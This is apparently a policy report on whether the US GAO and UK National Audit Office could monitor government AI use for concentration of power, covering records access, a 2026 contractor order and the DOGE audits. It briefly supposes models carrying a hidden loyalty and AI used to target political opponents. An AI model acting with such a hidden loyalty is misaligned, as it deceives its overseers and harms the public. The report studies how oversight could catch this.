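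Courts have read the words "directly pertain" differently. In *Eli Lilly v. Staats* (1978), a federal appeals court took a broad view of GAO's access to a drug company's records. Five years later, in *Bowsher v. Merck*, the Supreme Court took a narrower view, allowing GAO to see the direct costs of making the drugs the government had bought, but not the company's general spending on research, marketing and administration. An AI developer could argue by analogy that its training data and code history belong to a product it sells to everybody, and don't directly pertain to one department's subscription. If that argument succeeded, GAO couldn't demand the evidence needed to find a hidden loyalty unless the contract explicitly included it. The argument would be weaker for a model the company had built or altered for the government.

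The Pentagon also buys prototypes through "other transactions", agreements exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The law requires these agreements to include a clause giving GAO access to the company's records only when payments exceed $5 million. It exempts some companies that don't normally accept government audits, and lets a senior contracting official waive the clause in the public interest. A monitor of military AI would need to check which kind of agreement the Pentagon had signed before assuming that GAO had any right to the company's records.

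### The November 2026 order on contractors

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), that could make this route harder to use. According to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any "congressional request" concerning their work or communications with the executive. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the administration considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep certain information confidential. Companies that disobey may lose their contracts or eligibility for new ones.

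The order came shortly after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist Congress, but the privilege is "far from absolute", according to the Associated Press in *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (ABC News, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026). She also warned that whistleblower law wouldn't protect a company that lost its contracts for complying with a request from Congress.

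An executive order can't amend section 716, so GAO's legal rights are unchanged. It remains unclear whether a request from GAO counts as a "congressional request". Officials could plausibly say it does, because GAO is part of the legislative branch and does much of its work for committees. The White House budget office still has to write guidance on how contractors should comply, and that guidance may settle the question.

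If the order does cover GAO, it will have most of its effect before any case reaches court. A developer with large federal contracts may see a lawsuit for ignoring a subpoena as a smaller risk than losing government business for obeying one against the White House's wishes.

The order's definition of privileged material could also make AI use in particular harder to monitor. It includes exchanges between federal employees and contractors, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). When an official types a question into a rented model, the message may go to a contractor's server. The White House could try to treat whole usage logs as confidential communications with a contractor, even if the official only asked the software to sort a spreadsheet. A cautious company might accept that claim, although courts would not have to.

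### Intelligence agencies

GAO's difficulties with the intelligence agencies predate its dispute with Cheney. In 1988 it asked for intelligence files on Panama for a study of US policy towards the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. The National Security Council consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office replied that the Intelligence Oversight Act barred GAO from intelligence information altogether, according to Secrecy News' *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion*.

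That claim is much broader than anything in section 716, where the intelligence exception only prevents lawsuits and subpoenas. Agencies also applied the opinion broadly. The FBI cited it when refusing to let GAO review its counterterrorism programme. In June 2010 Gene Dodaro, then the acting comptroller general, complained to two senators that agencies were extending it to subjects GAO had long examined, such as staff vacancies in the FBI's Counterterrorism Division.

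Secrecy News called the opinion "demonstrably wrong". A Pentagon instruction explicitly allowed GAO to see defence intelligence information, and by March 2008 the government had cleared 73 GAO analysts for highly classified intelligence. Those clearances would have made little sense if the law barred the analysts from reading the material. Still, agencies tend to follow the Office of Legal Counsel, so even a weak opinion can keep records closed for decades if nobody can get a court to overrule it.

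Congress then required the director of national intelligence to write rules on GAO's access, and the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 114 in 2011. Under the directive, agencies should cooperate with GAO in general, which was an improvement on a complete ban. But they should generally not give GAO information for reviews of "core" intelligence work, meaning collection operations, analysis, counterintelligence and intelligence funding. Oversight of those subjects stays with the intelligence committees in Congress.

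In practice, GAO has its best chance of getting information from intelligence agencies on administrative subjects such as hiring, training, buildings and purchasing. It might be able to examine whether an agency followed the rules when it bought an AI system, but the agency's use of that system would usually be core intelligence work. If an agency used AI to watch the president's opponents, the evidence would probably be in the collection and analysis records that GAO is least likely to see.

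### A request for AI logs

Suppose the housing department rents a model from a company and uses it to choose which cities' grants to examine for fraud. GAO hears that the model seems to select cities run by the opposition more often. It decides to evaluate the programme under section 717 and asks for the list of users, the model's instructions and the logs. Cheney's argument about "existing law" would be weak here, because the department spends public money on the model and distributes the grants under statutes.

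| Record | Who probably holds it | GAO's route | Where the request could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User list | The department, which manages its staff's accounts | Section 716 request to the department | The department refuses, and a court dismisses GAO's lawsuit |
| The department's instructions to the model | The department | Section 716 request | The president or budget director certifies that they are deliberations or law enforcement records |
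| Logs on the department's systems | The department | Section 716 request | Certification, or the department has not kept the logs |
| Logs on the company's servers | The company | The contract's access clause, then a subpoena | The company has deleted them, or the White House claims privilege |
| The developer's own instructions and training records | The company | The access clause, if it reaches that far | The company argues that they don't directly pertain to the contract |

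Suppose the housing secretary ignores GAO's first request, so the comptroller general sends a formal one, which arrives on 1 March. The secretary has until 21 March to reply. If GAO reports the refusal on 22 March, the president and the budget director have until 11 April to certify that the records meet the conditions for secrecy. If neither does, GAO can sue from 12 April.

A certification would be easier to justify for some of these records than for others. The instructions might reveal how the department detects fraud, and some logs might show officials discussing a decision they had not yet made. A bare list of users contains neither, and it's difficult to see how disclosing it would substantially impair the government's work. GAO would be wise to request the list separately so that a dispute over the logs doesn't delay it. The list would at least show whether political appointees used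 the system, or only the staff who normally review grants.

If the contract made the logs the department's property and required the company to keep them for several years and return them on request, GAO could treat them as agency records and wouldn't need a subpoena. The contract could also list the developer's instructions and audit reports as records available to GAO, which would avoid an argument about what "directly pertains" to the contract. Congress could require such terms in every large AI contract without giving GAO new enforcement powers.

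If an intelligence agency rented the same model to decide which foreign messages its analysts should read, GAO could send the same letter, but the agency would cite the 1988 opinion or the 2011 directive. The president could designate the work as foreign intelligence, if that hadn't already happened, and GAO could then neither sue the agency nor subpoena the company. With some cooperation, GAO might still learn how the agency chose the supplier and trained its staff. But it would probably have to persuade one of the intelligence committees to demand the user list, the instructions or the logs.

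## How did those powers hold up in the audits of the Department of Government Efficiency?

The effectiveness of GAO's powers depended largely on each agency's cooperation. When agencies handed over their logs, auditors could establish who had access to which system, on which days and with what permissions. When agencies or the White House refused, GAO published what it had and listed what was missing. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone for records since 2025. Even the audits that went smoothly took a year or more.

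### What DOGE was

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. The order renamed the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the budget office, as the US DOGE Service and made it a separate unit in the Executive Office of the President. Each agency had to set up its own DOGE team, and agency heads had to give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems. Later orders expanded DOGE's work to cutting staff, regulations, contracts and grants. In February 2025 Trump said Elon Musk led the effort. A temporary organisation inside the US DOGE Service closed on 4 July 2026, but the Service can continue.

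DOGE is the closest thing to a real test of monitoring for concentration of power, because a small group close to the president gained access to payment, personnel and contract systems within weeks. An auditor examining DOGE needs much the same records as one examining an AI project run from the White House, such as user lists, permissions, logs and documents showing who works for whom.

The DOGE audits are a weaker test of AI oversight, because none of GAO's audits was designed to examine AI. Brookings noted that the agencies' AI inventories also omit what DOGE deployed. Official audits and inventories therefore reveal almost nothing about which AI tools DOGE used on the data it obtained. CyberScoop described a September 2025 Senate report on an alleged attempt to build a "master database" at the Social Security Administration by pooling data from several agencies. Such a database, if it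 existed, would make it much easier to use AI to enforce laws selectively against opponents.

### Audits with logs

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, processes most federal agencies' payments, including tax refunds, benefits and salaries. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), published on 28 April, examined the access that two DOGE employees had to the bureau's payment systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. The bureau gave GAO the tickets requesting access, the system logs and its forensic analysis of a laptop. It also let the auditors look at the accounts and permissions in the systems.

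From this evidence, GAO established that one employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The employee could also change data in one of them from 31 January to 1 February, because an administrator had misread the access request, but GAO found no evidence of any changes. The employee sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval, and the bureau's security tools failed to block it. The bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked.

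The auditors also found a gap in the records that no right of access could fill. The other employee had "over the shoulder" access, which meant asking bureau staff to open a system and show the data on their screens. This left no logs linked to the employee, so officials couldn't provide a full list of the systems involved. A monitor of government AI would have the same problem if a senior official told a junior one what to type into a model.

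On the same day, GAO published a second report, also titled *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), about the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Two people served as the board's DOGE team from 16 April to 25 July 2025 and asked for access to all seven of its personnel systems. Board staff created accounts for them that covered two of those systems. One person's permissions included approving changes to pay and purging documents. Neither person collected their laptop, and when GAO compared the access forms with the sign-in logs, it found that neither had signed in.

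The finding is clear, but it leaves out the most important period because GAO's review period began on 16 April, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. A member of the board's IT staff had alleged that DOGE staff arrived in March 2025, unlawfully accessed case files and exposed data to possible theft by foreign actors. By the time GAO wanted to verify the accounts' permissions, the board had deleted the accounts.

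### Audits without them

In *DOGE* (2026), published on 5 August, GAO tried to establish who had worked for DOGE in the Executive Office of the President, on what terms, and whether they had completed ethics training and declared their financial interests. The declarations mattered because some staff had large outside interests. Musk's companies received billions of dollars in federal contracts while he was in government, according to Defense One (2026).

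GAO identified 206 people, partly from court filings and public statements. It asked 25 agencies about those who had also worked for them. Nine supplied information on 64 people. Of these, 49 had completed ethics training, 18 had completed records training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Six replied that nobody met GAO's criteria. The other ten had not provided the information by 23 July 2026. Homeland Security sent its documents the next day, six months after the request and too late for GAO to use.

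The Labor Department gave GAO an incomplete reply. It said that none of its employees met the criteria but did not address people on loan from elsewhere, and GAO's other evidence showed that DOGE had lent staff to the department.

The Executive Office answered some questions, but it supplied none of the personnel documents GAO wanted and did not respond to requests for interviews. Its officials said that DOGE staff had received the same ethics training as everyone else there, but GAO had no way to check this claim. GAO also sent two letters for Musk to Tesla's offices. Someone signed for both, but Musk did not reply. After 17 months of work, GAO still didn't know what type of appointment more than 150 of the 206 people had held.

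A report followed a day later on DOGE's "Wall of Receipts", a web page of claimed savings. In July 2026 the page listed $110 billion in savings, but DOGE had not provided enough information to verify 96 per cent of its claims, according to MeriTalk (2026). DOGE did not respond to GAO's requests for information or interviews, so the auditors asked individual agencies about their contracts and leases.

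The most recent audit, GAO's second report titled *DOGE* (2026), was published on 29 September and covered data protection at six agencies. It found that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of them: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Those agencies did not provide enough information to show whether team members could view or change personal data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to questions about access.

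The security records GAO received were incomplete. The Education Department produced security rules signed by five of its six DOGE team members, but GAO said the department ignored repeated requests for the sixth signature.

| Audit | Evidence GAO obtained | What it could establish | Period of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | Access tickets, logs, laptop analysis | One employee's permissions by date, and an improper transfer of data | March 2025 to April 2026 |
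| Labour board | Access forms, sign-in logs | Nobody signed in during the period reviewed | April 2025 to April 2026 |
| DOGE staff | Training and disclosure information for 64 of 206 people | Many positions, but not the appointment type of more than 150 people | March 2025 to August 2026 |
| Six agencies | Partial answers on access from four, none from two | More than 23 systems, but not the level of access | March 2025 to September 2026 |

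The audits are an imperfect test of those powers, since an agency may cooperate because its records are harmless. The labour board's logs showed no sign-ins, so it had little to fear from sharing them. The Treasury is the stronger example because it supplied embarrassing records.

### The health department's refusal

At the Department of Health and Human Services, the dispute was over whether GAO could check what officials had told it. In February 2025 Bobby Scott, the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the House education committee, asked GAO to examine DOGE's access to systems at the health, education and labour departments. The health department supplied many documents, but its lawyers refused GAO's request for a walk-through, in which officials open a system while auditors watch. They also refused when GAO asked for screenshots and similar evidence instead, according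 to a letter from Scott (2026) to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

The department told GAO it was concerned that the material might differ from what it had produced in litigation. The concern could be innocent, since lawyers dislike giving an opponent two descriptions of the same events. But it could also mean that the department had told a court something inaccurate, and Scott asked Kennedy whether it had. At a hearing on 17 April 2026, Kennedy said he knew nothing about the issue, but he replied "Of course" when Scott asked him to commit the department to cooperating.

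A month later GAO still didn't have the material. *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, quotes an email in which a department lawyer wrote that the department's "position has not changed" and that it wanted to close the audit. The department's spokeswoman said it had been responsive and had produced documents several times. Both accounts can be true, because GAO had many documents but could not compare them with the systems, which it had done at the Treasury.

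The limits of section 716 could matter in a dispute like this, because it isn't clear that a live demonstration, or a screenshot nobody has taken yet, counts as a record. The department doesn't seem to have argued that they aren't records, but a department that wanted to keep auditors away from an AI system could.

### The objection to ranking members

Some agencies argued that GAO had no authority to audit them at the request of a ranking member. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that NOAA's general counsel made this argument in the six-agency audit. Three other agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden". GAO replied that it had often obtained similar information in earlier cybersecurity audits, and that none of these reasons reduced its right to the information.

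The objection looks legally weak, because GAO doesn't need a request to start an evaluation, and an agency's duty to supply information doesn't depend on who wanted the audit. Agencies have also raised it inconsistently. All seven legislators who requested the labour board audit were Democrats, four of them ranking members, but the board still handed over its logs. The Pentagon and the Justice Department also supplied information for the personnel report, which four Democrats had requested.

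The objection still worked in practice because nobody forced the agencies to drop it. It will be less useful to them from January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses and their ranking members become committee chairs. But a monitor needs the same access every year, regardless of which party controls Congress.

### Which agencies resisted?

GAO's access problems went beyond DOGE. In May 2026 its leaders told staff that GAO had met "significant access issues" since Trump returned to office. They named the budget office (OMB), the housing, commerce and education departments, and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). A source at GAO said another agency, closely controlled by the White House, had refused even basic interviews for an audit that began in 2025.

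In April 2025, while GAO was pursuing 39 investigations of frozen funds, the comptroller general told senators that OMB had not answered questions about the freezes (Tully-McManus, 2025, in *GAO*). When the CFPB refused for much of 2025 to cooperate with a study of its staff cuts, GAO's analysts turned to publicly available court filings, official notices and press releases.

OMB then put its view of GAO into formal guidance in March 2026, when its director, Russell Vought, revised Circular A-123, which covers the internal controls agencies use against fraud, waste and error. Vought wrote in the circular (OMB, 2026) that earlier versions had "overly deferred" to outside bodies such as GAO, whose views do not bind the executive.

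Agencies are free to reject GAO's recommendations, but they have less freedom on internal controls than the circular implies. Nextgov's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026) pointed out that Congress in 1982 required agencies to set up controls that meet the comptroller general's standards. The passage about deference doesn't tell agencies to withhold records, and many of the refusals came before it. Still, *OMB's Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO*, from the watchdog group POGO, warned that agencies could take the passage as a signal to cooperate less. Vought had said in September 2025 that GAO "shouldn't exist".

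OMB already follows GAO's advice less than most agencies do. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), OMB had implemented 50 per cent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 per cent across the government.

Vought also has a conflict of interest in the DOGE audits. The personnel report lists him among the four people who led DOGE's work, and as budget director he can, in some cases, stop GAO from suing for records by certifying them.

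### How unusual is this?

Despite these refusals, GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS in June 2026 that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need" and that GAO was still publishing. GAO doesn't count how many audits run into access problems, so nobody outside can check her statement or measure the trend. Access could also be much worse in the most sensitive audits than in the average one.

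Delays are not new either. In 2024 GAO complained that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly held up information, and GAO had to ask members of Congress to intervene. It eventually found errors that had led 432,000 fewer people to submit the federal student aid form. For another audit, on a senator's block on military promotions, GAO approached 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders, and none would talk to the auditors.

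Since 2025, agencies seem to have begun denying requests outright and stopped supplying material they used to provide readily. Pressure from Congress eventually led the Education Department to release the information under Biden, whereas under Trump, Kennedy's promise to a ranking member had produced nothing a month later.

### How late were the findings?

The audit reports came late. GAO published its Treasury report almost 15 months after the DOGE employee with direct access to the department's payment systems resigned on 6 February 2025. The labour board report came nine months after the DOGE team's assignment had ended. The personnel report appeared a month after DOGE's temporary organisation closed and more than a year after Musk left. At least 128 of the 206 people had given up their positions by the end of January 2026. The six-agency report came out 20 months after Trump created DOGE.

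Cooperation saved a few months at most. The two audits with good logs took about 12 and 13 months, while the personnel and six-agency audits took about 17 and 18. Some of that difference must come from the audits' size, since the personnel audit covered 25 agencies and the labour board audit only one. If an agency was using AI to pick political targets, a report after 12 months might help punish those responsible, but it would probably come too late to protect the people targeted.

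GAO's late findings also may not lead to fixes. The Treasury's payments bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations in April 2026. By September it had implemented none of the six, according to GAO's report on the other agencies.

Courts got some of the facts much sooner than GAO did. In February 2025 a DOGE staff member at the Education Department stated in a court declaration that one of six people working on DOGE's projects there had not completed ethics training. The department gave GAO no training records for the personnel report, so the auditors quoted the declaration 18 months later. A judge can demand a sworn answer within days, but only on the issues in the lawsuit.

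### Has GAO gone to court?

GAO doesn't appear to have sued for records since 2025, despite the refusals. In May 2026 its leaders advised staff to consider narrowing their requests and to track deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in when an agency did not respond. Senator Elizabeth Warren told NOTUS that Congress should start issuing subpoenas.

GAO has reasons to be careful about suing. It lost its suit over Cheney's task force because the court found it lacked standing, and after a second defeat on the same ground, every agency would know it could refuse safely. GAO has also had only an acting head since the end of 2025. But holding back does harm too, because agencies have now seen that they can ignore GAO for 18 months and face nothing worse than a critical report.

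Outside groups that went to court over DOGE's records have not had a quick answer either. *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Court stayed an order in 2025 that would have made DOGE produce documents, and agreed in October 2026 to take the case. DOGE maintains that its files are presidential records. National Archives officials told GAO that a sitting president has exclusive responsibility for managing such records. A president who ran an AI project from the White House could try to claim that its logs are presidential records too.

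## Could the UK National Audit Office do the job?

The NAO could do much of the job. Its head chooses what to examine, ministers can't dismiss him, and he has a legal right to see departments' documents. But he isn't allowed to question the merits of a policy objective. If ministers openly decided to use AI to gain more control over the state, he could describe the missing checks but couldn't conclude that the decision was wrong.

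### Appointment, removal and money

The Comptroller and Auditor General, currently Gareth Davies, heads the NAO. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the prime minister proposes a candidate to the House of Commons with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. By convention, the chair is an opposition MP. If the Commons approves, the monarch appoints the candidate for ten years, and nobody can serve twice.

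Removing the auditor general takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, so a government with a Commons majority would also have to win in the House of Lords, where it often lacks one. Ministers can't easily use his pay to pressure him either, because it is settled before he starts and can't depend on performance. They also can't immediately reward a lenient auditor with a job, because for two years after leaving he may not take a Crown appointment or work for any body that the auditor general audits, apart from a few other public audit posts.

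The NAO has around 1,100 staff and cost £110 million to run in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Each year the auditor general and the NAO's chair submit a budget to the Public Accounts Commission, which can change it before it goes to the Commons. Under the National Audit Act 1983, the commission consists of the Public Accounts Committee's chair, the Leader of the House (a government minister) and seven MPs who are not ministers. It must consider any advice from the Treasury but doesn't have to follow it. The NAO's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) notes that a department also can't switch to a friendlier auditor, because the law names the auditor general as its auditor.

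### What the auditors can see

The 1983 Act lets the auditor general examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a public body has used its resources. For these value-for-money examinations, he can see any document he reasonably requires, and anyone who holds it or is accountable for it must give him the explanations he reasonably needs. An official who produced an AI system's usage log would therefore also have to explain its entries. But this right applies only where a document exists. Like GAO, the NAO has no explicit power to test how a department's model responds to unlawful orders.

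The documents must also be in the custody or under the control of the body the NAO is examining. Logs on a supplier's server probably meet that condition if the contract lets the department call for them. A developer's training data probably don't meet it, so the NAO would struggle to investigate a hidden loyalty unless the department had negotiated access to the data when it bought the system.

Policing is another gap. The NAO can examine local authorities as a group, but the Act excludes chief constables and the Metropolitan Police commissioner from these examinations. Auditors studying facial recognition or predictive policing would probably have to work mainly from Home Office documents.

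### Could an audit report unchecked power?

The main limit is section 6 of the 1983 Act, which gives the auditor general no right to "question the merits of the policy objectives" of a department. "Policy" includes any government policy that relates to the department's functions, so a prime minister's decision to automate work across Whitehall would have the same protection as a single minister's.

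Suppose a department gives grants to charities. A team of 150 officials used to decide which charities met the published criteria, and any of them could refuse to sign off a cut. The department replaces them with an AI system, and the minister's political advisers can change its instructions without approval. Over the next year, charities that have criticised the government lose their grants more often than other charities.

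The NAO could investigate this quite thoroughly. If the published aim is to fund charities that meet the criteria, a system's failure to do so because it penalises critics is a finding about effectiveness. The auditors could compare the system's decisions with the criteria and report how often the advisers changed its instructions.

The same evidence would be less useful if the minister had announced that grants should go to charities that support the government's priorities. The system would then be doing what the policy intended. The auditors could still describe how it worked, but they couldn't object to its purpose.

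| Possible finding | Could the NAO report it? |
|---|---|
| The department paid too much for the system | Yes, as a failure of economy |
| The system cut grants to charities that met the published criteria | Yes, as a failure of effectiveness |
| Advisers can change the instructions without approval, and nobody records the changes | Yes, as a missing control |
| No official can now refuse to carry out a cut | Probably, as a description of how the scheme works |
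| Ministers should not have this much control over charities' money | No, because it questions a policy objective |

MPs, journalists and judges could draw the last conclusion from the two findings above it. But after reporting a missing control, the NAO would normally recommend adding one. The department could then keep a log and have a second political adviser approve each change. That would address the NAO's criticism, but the minister would still control the grants.

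For most of the bodies whose annual accounts it audits, the NAO also gives an opinion on whether they spent their money as Parliament intended. If the minister had no legal authority to withhold grants from critics, the auditor general could say so in that opinion, without waiting for a special study. That wouldn't help if Parliament had given the minister wide discretion.

Other parliamentary bodies can criticise the policy itself. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies, including Palantir and Microsoft, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. The NAO could give such a committee the facts and leave the political judgement to its MPs.

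### What the NAO has done on AI

In autumn 2023 the NAO surveyed government bodies about their use of AI, and 87 replied. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37 per cent of them had deployed AI, with 74 uses in total, and 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. The survey left out simple rule-based automation, AI features that come with other software, and employees' own use of public chatbots. These figures are now out of date. *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, from the trade site Compare the Cloud, reports that 63 per cent of departments have a formal AI strategy, compared with 21 per cent of the wider group of bodies in the NAO's survey.

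Some of the answers are relevant to monitoring power concentration. Of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, 24 always or usually had a named person accountable for each use. Only 15 always or usually identified AI uses at the level of the whole organisation before deploying them. In the other 17, a team might start using AI before senior managers knew about it and could tell an auditor.

The NAO drew more ordinary conclusions from this evidence. It warned of "risks to value for money" if the government didn't decide whether the Cabinet Office or the science department was responsible for the strategy for adopting AI. It took wider adoption as the goal and asked how well the government was preparing for it, as one would expect from an auditor that can't question policy.

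Still, the survey gave Parliament a count that ministers don't seem able to provide. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use. The NAO could repeat its survey each year and add questions about who can change a system's instructions and which human approvals the system has replaced. This wouldn't need a new law, because the auditor general already has "complete discretion" over his work, within statutory limits.

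In May 2026 the NAO published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* for the audit and risk committees of public bodies. It suggests they ask whether somebody is clearly accountable for AI inside third-party products, and how the organisation will decide to stop or expand a pilot. It also warns about pilots that drift into everyday use without proper controls, which is one way an agency could lose a human check without anybody deciding to remove it. But the committees would put these questions to their own managers, so the answers need not reach Parliament.

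The guide does show that the NAO is willing to contradict ministers. The government has promoted a figure of £45 billion a year in savings from digitisation. The NAO wrote that real-world experience doesn't yet support promises that AI's productivity gains will save organisations large sums.

On the other hand, the NAO isn't neutral about whether the government should use more AI. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, commits it to supporting well-managed innovation and considering whether public bodies are missing opportunities to use AI. In March 2026 Davies signed a joint letter with the chancellor and the Public Accounts Committee's chair that encouraged ministers and senior officials to be more innovative in procurement. This doesn't mean the NAO would soften a finding. But a monitor might sometimes have to warn a department to leave a job to people, and that advice would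 be awkward for an organisation that generally promotes adoption.

In the strategy the NAO also promises "independent assurance" over how the bodies it audits use AI. It expects to produce a few case studies in 2026–27. From 2027 to 2029 it plans to consider AI routinely wherever it affects services, financial management or major programmes, and to learn more about which AI the government is using. Auditing AI becomes a normal part of all its work only in the 2030s. The plan is sensible for an organisation that has to train its staff, but it's slow compared with the spread of AI through government.

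The value-for-money questions in the strategy concern outcomes, bias, poor data, governance, transparency and accountability. The last three could cover much of what a monitor would want to know, if the auditors read them broadly. The NAO's early work has been narrower. In October 2026 it published *Productivity improvement*, a short piece that presents a transcription tool for probation officers as an example of how the public sector might save time. The strategy also provides for talks with Parliament, from 2027–28, about how AI affects the NAO's role and remit. MPs could use those talks to ask for regular reports on human approvals and access to the strongest models.

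### What happens after a report

The NAO can't order a department to do anything, so its influence depends heavily on the Public Accounts Committee, which bases most of its inquiries on NAO reports. The committee questions senior officials in public and makes recommendations. The government replies in the Treasury Minutes and later publishes updates. The December *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) covers recommendations going back to the 2017–19 session of Parliament.

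The inquiry into government AI shows how long this can take. The NAO reported in March 2024, a general election followed that July, and the committee held its hearing on 30 January 2025. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025), lists the science department's most senior official and the civil service's chief operating officer among the witnesses, with Davies also present.

In its own *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published in March, the committee found that public bodies had put only 33 records on the website where they are supposed to describe the algorithms that help them make decisions. The NAO had counted 74 uses of AI more than a year earlier, although not all of them would have needed a record. The committee gave the science department six months to report on compliance and on its spending controls for high-risk AI.

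The government formally replied in the June *Treasury Minutes* (2025). In May 2026 the department wrote that it would miss most of its deadlines, which had moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote again in June about the shortage of digital skills. The department's top official, Emran Mian (2026), replied on 14 July with a list of programmes and admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of how much AI expertise it would need.

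That same month, the prime minister abolished the science department. Privacy Laws & Business reports in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* that the department's work went to two others and that the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office. The NAO had complained in 2024 about divided responsibility for AI, and the government had responded by putting the science department in charge. The committee now has to get the remaining answers from different officials.

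The government has taken some action on at least one of the committee's recommendations, which was to track money meant for replacing old computer systems. By December 2025, the Government Digital Service and the Treasury were monitoring departments to stop them spending it on other things, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). But officials had told the committee about this plan before it published its report, so it's hard to know how much credit the MPs deserve.

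The NAO's wider record has the same ambiguity. The government fully or partly accepted 96 per cent of its recommendations in the six years to March 2025, but accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. Parliament does keep pressing departments for answers. The science department missed its deadlines, but more than a year after the inquiry its most senior official was still explaining himself in published letters. GAO couldn't get even an explanation from several US agencies over DOGE.

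### The intelligence agencies

The NAO audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, and its right of access to documents under the 1983 Act has no exception for secret ones. Auditors with the right clearances could examine how GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, bought an AI system and whether it worked. Publishing the findings would be much harder. The Act allows the auditor general to report to the Commons but doesn't require him to, so a sensitive report could stay private.

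Parliament leaves most oversight of the intelligence agencies to its Intelligence and Security Committee. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee has nine members from both Houses, none of them ministers. It can examine the spending, administration and policies of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Its access to operations is more limited and normally excludes ongoing ones unless the government agrees. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information.

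If an agency used AI to watch the prime minister's opponents, the committee could ask what the system cost and what rules governed it, but it might not see the list of targets while the operation continued. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who inspects the agencies' use of surveillance powers, would have a better chance of seeing the list, because agency staff must provide the documents and information the commissioner needs. An inspection could include the records of an AI system that sorted intercepted messages.

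Both bodies depend on the prime minister, which matters for power concentration. The prime minister appoints the commissioner and nominates the committee's members, whom the two Houses must approve. The prime minister can also remove material from either body's reports on security grounds before publication. These arrangements may work well when an agency misbehaves without the prime minister's knowledge, but they offer less protection when the prime minister is responsible.

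### How does the NAO compare with GAO?

The NAO has more freedom than GAO to choose its subjects. GAO must carry out the evaluations that Congress or its committees request, whereas the auditor general only has to consider the Public Accounts Committee's proposals. He could study power concentration every year even if most MPs wanted him to spend the money on studying hospitals. But GAO has more freedom in its conclusions, because the law that empowers it to evaluate programmes doesn't ban it from questioning policy objectives.

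GAO has the clearer means of enforcing access, on paper, because US law sets out how it can sue for records. The UK's 1983 Act sets out no such procedure and no penalty for refusing. The NAO could presumably ask a court to enforce its right, but it would more probably turn to the Public Accounts Committee, which can call for documents and summon the official responsible. If the official still refused, the committee would need the whole House of Commons to act, and the government could use its majority to block that.

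The biggest difference between Britain and the United States is that a British government usually controls the Commons. The auditor general therefore reports to a chamber led by the ministers he is examining. When the Public Accounts Committee published its AI report, nine of its 16 members belonged to the governing Labour Party. In Washington, the president's opponents can control Congress, as they will from January 2027, and they then have a strong reason to pursue findings that embarrass the administration.

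The opposition chair, the ten-year term and the need for a vote in the Lords protect the auditor general from a hostile majority. But the opposition chair rests on convention, and the other two protections come from ordinary Acts of Parliament. A British government with a disciplined majority could change the law in its favour, even if the Lords delayed it. A US president who wanted to change the law governing GAO would need Congress to pass the bill.

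## What would a revived Office of Technology Assessment or a parliamentary science office add?

A revived OTA or a parliamentary science office would add technical expertise and staff whose job is to look ahead, but little power to obtain records. In 1985 OTA asked federal agencies what surveillance technology they used, and 142 parts of the government answered within about two months. So a legislature's science office can collect evidence about government technology fairly quickly. But the agencies largely decided how much to tell OTA, and it didn't ask the CIA or the National Security Agency.

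### How OTA worked

Congress set up OTA because legislators disliked relying on the executive for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained in 1972 that the agencies' experts left Congress "outmanned and outgunned". Those agencies were also proposing most of the new technology that legislators had to judge. Critics of the executive AI institutes have a similar worry.

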